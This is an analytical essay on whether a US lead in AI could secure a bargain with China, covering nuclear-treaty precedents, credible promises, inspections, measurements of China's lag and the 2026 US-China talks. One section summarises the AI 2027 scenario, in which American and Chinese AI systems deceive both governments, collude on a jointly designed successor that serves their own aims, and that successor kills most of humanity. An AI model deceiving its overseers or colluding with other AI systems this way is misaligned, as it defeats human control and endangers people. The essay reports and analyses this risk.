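### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Aschenbrenner models his offer on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Amodei compares his to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Under Eisenhower's programme, the United States supplied other countries with research reactors, uranium and training in return for promises of peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, became responsible for inspections. The Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb and did not stop building more in exchange for help with reactors, and the United States kept building them too.

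The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons. Those countries promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Most of them had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any. West Germany and Japan could have built them, but the United States had promised to defend both countries, and nobody is offering China a similar promise.

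The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers little guidance on dealing with a peer that already has the technology. China tested its first bomb in 1964, so when it joined the treaty in 1992 it was one of the five countries allowed to keep their arsenals. For AI, Aschenbrenner would instead put China among the countries that promise to go without the technology.

South Africa comes closer, because it built its own nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. In Pauly's account, it gave them up because it didn't want a Black-majority government to inherit them, not as part of a bargain. Pressure had failed in the 1970s and 1980s because the government expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about the bomb.

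Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, limited both sides. A similar agreement on AI would have to limit the United States too, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei compares his bargain to those agreements.

A defender could say that both are good precedents for most of the world. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. Countries without advanced AI of their own might well accept a share of the benefits and agree to some rules, which is how Amodei's coalition would begin. But sharing has risks. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes.

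### Reputation and public promises

In the survey experiment, a record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. Cebul and colleagues argue that such a record might help because it suggests that a state's aims are limited and gives the state a reputation to lose, since other countries won't trust its next promise if it breaks this one. They cite Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and spent years reassuring Germany's neighbours. They credit this restraint and reassurance with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades.

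A decisive advantage in AI would undermine the leader's reputational reason for keeping its promises. A state protects its reputation because it expects to need other countries' trust later, but one that could permanently impose its will on everybody might never need that trust again. The United States would start with a mixed record of keeping its promises. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after long efforts to convince Muammar Qaddafi that he wouldn't be attacked anyway. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped to topple him. The United States also withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

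A leader can also stake its reputation at home. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, presents a model in which assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. Cebul and his co-authors say that a public promise works in this model because voters punish a leader who breaks it, but they doubt that voters reliably do this. Many Americans might approve of a president who demanded more from China, and a later president could say that the promise was a predecessor's.

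Pauly advises narrowing the threat. A US government could offer to lift a particular set of chip controls in return for a particular limit on computing power, and leave Taiwan and human rights out of the deal. China could then meet that single demand and see those controls lifted. Congress would have to agree in advance, since it could otherwise impose the same controls again for another reason. Amodei's essays make this separation difficult, because they combine a bargain over AI with support for weakening autocracies from inside.

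Pauly also argues that side payments don't remove a target's suspicion, whereas Sechser thinks they can compensate the target for what it loses by giving in. Pauly and Sechser may be talking about different fears. Medicines could compensate China for lost prestige but wouldn't protect it from an attack.

### Exchanging concessions in stages

The two sides could split the deal into small steps instead of relying on one large promise. China would close some data centres, the United States would deliver part of what it owed, and either could stop if the other cheated. Suppose that full compliance would raise p from 0.7 to 0.9 in ten equal steps. After seven steps, with p at 0.84, fighting would still be worth slightly more than nothing to China, but after eight, with p at 0.86, China would have nothing to gain from it. For China to accept the rest of the deal, the United States would therefore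 need to have delivered enough irreversible benefits by the seventh step.

An American government could easily cut off China's access to an American AI model, but it couldn't take back the formula for a drug or the design of a power plant after sharing it. Advanced chips would also be hard to recover once installed in China, but they would strengthen China and reduce the American lead. The offers that best protect China from a broken promise are therefore often the ones an American government would least like to make.

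Steps also fail if compliance brings no reward. According to Cebul and colleagues, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained during the inspections of the 1990s that Iraq could go from 20% to 70% compliance and still see no progress from the other side. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly describes Saddam telling his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose to do without the inspectors.

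### Inspections in both directions

Inspections mainly let the leader check whether the rival is complying. Article IX of a draft treaty on AI would have each country set up its own agency to keep track of researchers and punish those who did forbidden work. Such an agency could stop a reckless company, but it wouldn't protect China from a decision by the American government itself. For that, China would need its own inspectors in American data centres. They might be able to tell how much computing power a project was using and whether it was training a new model, but not whether a future president would keep the agreement.

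Inspecting China creates a further problem, because a full list of its data centres would also be a list of targets. Pauly suggests that the stronger side share what it already knows. Before the 2003 deal, the United States and Britain showed Libya intelligence from inside the black-market network that had been selling it nuclear technology. Libya could then admit to its purchases without revealing much. Washington could likewise show Beijing which Chinese data centres it had found before asking for a declaration. But this would also show Beijing which ones Washington had missed, and perhaps how it had found the others, so American intelligence agencies would probably object.

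### Sharing control

The United States could also make its promise difficult to break. The largest American data centres could use chips that run a major training job only with digital keys from both governments, and Chinese engineers could inspect the chips on site. To trust this arrangement, China would have to know that the United States had no other data centres of the same size and that replacing the locked chips would take months.

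But American soldiers could still seize the building and start replacing them. The keys would then give China a warning, which would be useful only if China could respond. Suppose the leader would gain 0.4 by breaking the agreement, and the rival could respond with an attack that had a 50% chance of inflicting a loss of 1. The leader's expected loss of 0.5 would exceed its gain, so it would keep its promise. If better defences cut the attack's chance of success to 30%, the expected loss would fall to 0.3, and the leader would gain by breaking the agreement.

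The rival's difficulty in trusting the leader is one argument for leaving data centres exposed to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. A leader whose projects can be sabotaged has a reason to keep its promises, and the rival knows it. But Aschenbrenner expects the leader to be almost invulnerable by the time it makes its offer. To be believed, the leader would have to give up some of the security that made China willing to negotiate.

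### An AI that enforces the treaty

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more radical solution. Pruet and colleagues group it with *Situational Awareness* as an account of how a small early lead could become decisive, but in one of its two endings the race finishes with a treaty. The American and Chinese AI systems suggest that both countries replace them with a single successor, designed jointly by the two systems, and refit their hardware to run only that successor. The governments no longer have to trust each other, because neither controls the system that enforces the peace. But the AIs have been deceiving both governments, and the successor serves the AIs' own aims and eventually kills most of humanity.

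For such a treaty to be credible, both governments would need to check how the AI enforcer was designed and trained. It would have to run on hardware that neither could secretly alter, and control enough force to stop the stronger side from cheating. It would also need to have the goal of enforcing the treaty. This last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by examining its weights, and either side might have sabotaged the training.

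In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2024) applies bargaining theory to a conflict between people and AI systems. He argues that people would find it hard to measure AI systems' abilities, and that a sudden jump in those abilities would make earlier bargains hard to keep. An AI enforcer that kept improving could therefore recreate the original problem, with both governments as the weaker side. One of Goldstein's remedies is to cap improvements in AI. A capped enforcer would be easier to trust, but a newer system might outwit it, so the treaty would have to cap every other powerful AI too.

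Two governments that each expected a ruinous war might accept an enforcer they only partly trusted, especially if they already relied on similar systems to run their armed forces. But the leader would have to give the enforcer power over its own military, and it would have the most reason to do that while it still feared losing. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make the offer once it is sure to win, when it would have less reason to give up that power.

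## What becomes of a settlement if the lead closes?

Even if the United States kept all its promises, China might break the settlement once it had caught up. The three strategies need the American lead to last for very different lengths of time.

| Strategy | What the lead is for | Length of lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Winning a war decisively | One to three years, or a few months if progress becomes very fast |
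| Aschenbrenner | Time to make AI safe | About two years; two months leaves no margin |
| Amodei | Getting China to accept the coalition's terms | No figure; the lead can be temporary, and AI might extend it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Demanding inspections by threatening sabotage | None; a state that is behind can make the threat |

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. By this measure, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

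These scores are uncertain. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with an uncertainty range of 141 to 147. The best American score rose by about one point a month between April and November 2025, so the range covers about six months of progress at that rate.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, then estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together, so that

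chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's own tests had suggested about two. By CAISI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

The gap looks smaller in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, but on cyber tasks it matched one from only four months earlier. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the leading open models through most of 2025.

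AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. Its figure is informative about China only because both open models it tested are Chinese. Epoch AI likewise finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. This isn't the gap between the US and China, because the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed and OpenAI has released an open one.

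Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that China's lag could grow to about nine months from a starting point of three to six months, which is Mozilla's estimate for open models. The article also cites a newer Epoch estimate of a different gap, which puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Other evidence suggests that China has almost caught up, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap in test scores had shrunk from 15% early in 2026 to 3% by October. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, and Anthropic's scored 83.4. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of hard science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on an unpublished programming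 test they scored 44% and 78%. The programming test is probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

Most of these estimates put China four to eight months behind. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of that size would decide a war only if AI progress became very fast.

All of these estimates also compare only released models, and either country's companies may have better ones that they haven't released. A lead in models also isn't the same as a lead in military power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to a military test. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5, but nobody was defending the network. If two armies each need ten years to buy a new weapon, a seven-month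 gap between their countries' AI models may make no difference.

### When the power behind the terms is gone

Suppose the United States wins a settlement while it is far ahead, and China then catches up. Let p_later be the leader's chance of winning a war after the lead has shrunk. The settlement is safe from war only if the leader's share is still within the bargaining range, which means that

x ≤ p_later + c_R

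With p back at 0.5 and a war cost of 0.15, the leader's share is limited to 0.65. A leader that had won 0.9 would have to give some back, because the rival would rather fight than accept 0.1.

The leader keeps 0.65 only if it makes the final offer in the new negotiation. If the rival makes it, the leader gets 0.35, which is less than the 0.5 it had before it demanded anything. If the leader had asked for only 0.65 when it was strongest, the rival would have had no credible threat later, and the leader could have kept the full 0.65.

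Whether a leader gains by asking for more depends on how long its lead lasts and who makes the final offer after the lead closes. As before, suppose each side values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year. If the rival will make the later offer, a leader that takes 0.9 and then falls to 0.35 does better than one that settles for a permanent 0.65 only if its lead lasts at least about seven and a half years. If the leader will make the later offer, it should take the 0.9 however short its lead is. A government that can't tell who will make that offer has some reason to ask for less.

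Nuclear weapons make some settlements last longer. If war would cost each side 0.4, the rival would accept a share of 0.1 even at p_later = 0.5. The leader might therefore keep any territory it had gained. But China could break a ban on superintelligence by quietly restarting its programme, and the United States would then have to decide whether to start a war. If the breach returned both sides to 0.5, the United States would gain from fighting only if its chance of winning were still above 90%. The kind of settlement Aschenbrenner wants is thus harder to preserve than a new border would be.

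When Chinese leaders think about terms imposed on a weaker country, they have in mind those imposed on China after the First Opium War. Britain took Hong Kong Island in 1842, and in the following years several foreign powers gained the right to try their own citizens in China under their own laws. Britain and the United States gave up that right in 1943, and Britain returned Hong Kong in 1997. The terms lasted for generations because China took generations to recover. A country whose AI laboratories are seven months behind might be able to undo such terms much sooner.

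### Could AI keep the lead open?

Amodei thinks a temporary lead could become durable because AI helps build better AI, but faster research doesn't necessarily make a lead last longer.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and each side's effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the leader has nearly four times as much as the rival. AI then takes over the leader's research, and the leader's effective compute grows by five orders of magnitude in one year before growth returns to its old rate. The rival goes through the same explosion seven months later. The leader's advantage rises to about 800-fold, stays there for five months, and then falls back to nearly fourfold over the next seven months.

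The leader was seven months ahead the whole time. To make its superiority last, it would have to use those months to disable the rival's programme or get the rival to accept limits. Otherwise its lead grows only if something, such as a chip shortage, makes the rival's intelligence explosion slower than its own. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's next AI chip will do about one twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's Rubin.

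Copying can narrow a lead. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), three American security agencies said on 8 September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation. This is evidence that Chinese companies learn from the models' answers, not that they have stolen the models' weights. Distillation would be less useful in an intelligence explosion, since a developer could keep its best models to itself, leaving rivals no answers to learn from.

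In an intelligence explosion, theft of the weights would matter much more, although a thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. A leader with good security and most of the world's computing power would therefore have the best chance of making its lead permanent. Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, and the evidence so far shows the gap widening and narrowing. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

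### A settlement that fixes the balance

The leader could also write the balance of power into the agreement. In the example, a share of 0.9 survives as long as p_later is at least 0.75. A limit on China's computing power that kept p_later at or above that level would therefore protect the rest of the settlement. Aschenbrenner's fixed ratio of computing power could work this way.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, and the three countries scrapped ships to comply. They also began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. The treaty maintained the balance for more than a decade, but Japan's government came to want a larger fleet. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

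In AI, better algorithms might play the role that cruisers did. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so after two years a developer could do the same work with a tenth of the chips. A fixed ratio would preserve the balance if both sides' algorithms improved equally fast. But if the limit was also meant to keep China below the computing power needed for superintelligence, the limit would have to fall tenfold every two years. China would have to accept a new cut each time, or agree in advance to cuts that would eventually affect ordinary commercial AI.

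Export controls offer some evidence on whether the United States could maintain the balance in chips without China's consent. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Qian also considers advanced chips and memory China's main constraint and argues that the country's abundant electricity can't make up for the shortage.

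But controls also encourage China to replace what it can't buy. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg Intelligence figures, sees the same effort as a reason to doubt that American supremacy will last. If controls work for only a few years, as Amodei expects, Bessent could be right about those years and Lea about the period after them.

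A settlement could extend that period by adding inspections and a Chinese promise not to build certain chip factories. But China would be giving up its best way of escaping the settlement later, so it would want much more in return, or much stronger assurance, than for a five-year limit.

### Institutions that are costly to undo

Some arrangements outlast the power that created them because replacing them is expensive or risky. If overturning the settlement costs the rival an extra k, the limit becomes

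x ≤ p_later + c_R + k

With k = 0.1, the leader in the example can keep 0.75 instead of 0.65.

The best-known case is the United Nations Security Council, where the main victors of the Second World War took permanent seats with vetoes in 1945. Britain and France still have theirs, although India now has a larger economy than either and no permanent seat. Changing the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so none can lose its seat against its will. An AI agency founded while the United States is ahead could give it a similar veto.

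But a veto over the rules doesn't stop a country from ignoring them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. Its government evidently thought this was worth the heavy sanctions and isolation that resulted.

Commercial ties might be harder to abandon than a treaty. If hospitals, banks and power companies in a hundred countries depended on the coalition's AI, switching to another supplier could take years. This would help Amodei's coalition keep its members. It would do less to bind China, which has its own models. The free models that Chinese companies publish also already make it easier for other countries to leave.

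The current US government shows little interest in building such an institution. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States would oppose any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

### What the 2026 talks can tell us

The United States has nonetheless begun to talk to China about AI while it is ahead. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident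 channel* (Stan, 2026) described the dialogue as covering both risks and benefits.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

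As officials have described them, these terms apply equally to both countries. China hasn't agreed to limit its chips or models, or to stop competing. The agreement may have made both countries somewhat safer, and neither government has described a threat or an offer that produced it. Two equally advanced countries might have signed the same agreement if both feared accidents. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

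The AI terms were also part of a larger negotiation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce until 10 January 2027 among the results of the earlier meetings. China may have agreed to talk about AI because it wanted lower tariffs, or the United States may have agreed because it wanted to sell more farm goods. The full terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which concession was made in return for which.

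Better evidence of leverage would be a limit that China accepted and the United States didn't, or a Chinese concession on AI in exchange for access to chips. So far the United States seems not to be bargaining with its lead. It tightened the chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

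The warning channel may last even if the lead disappears. Whether ahead, behind or level, each side would want to know if an AI system had escaped the other's control, so neither would gain much by abandoning the channel when the balance changed.
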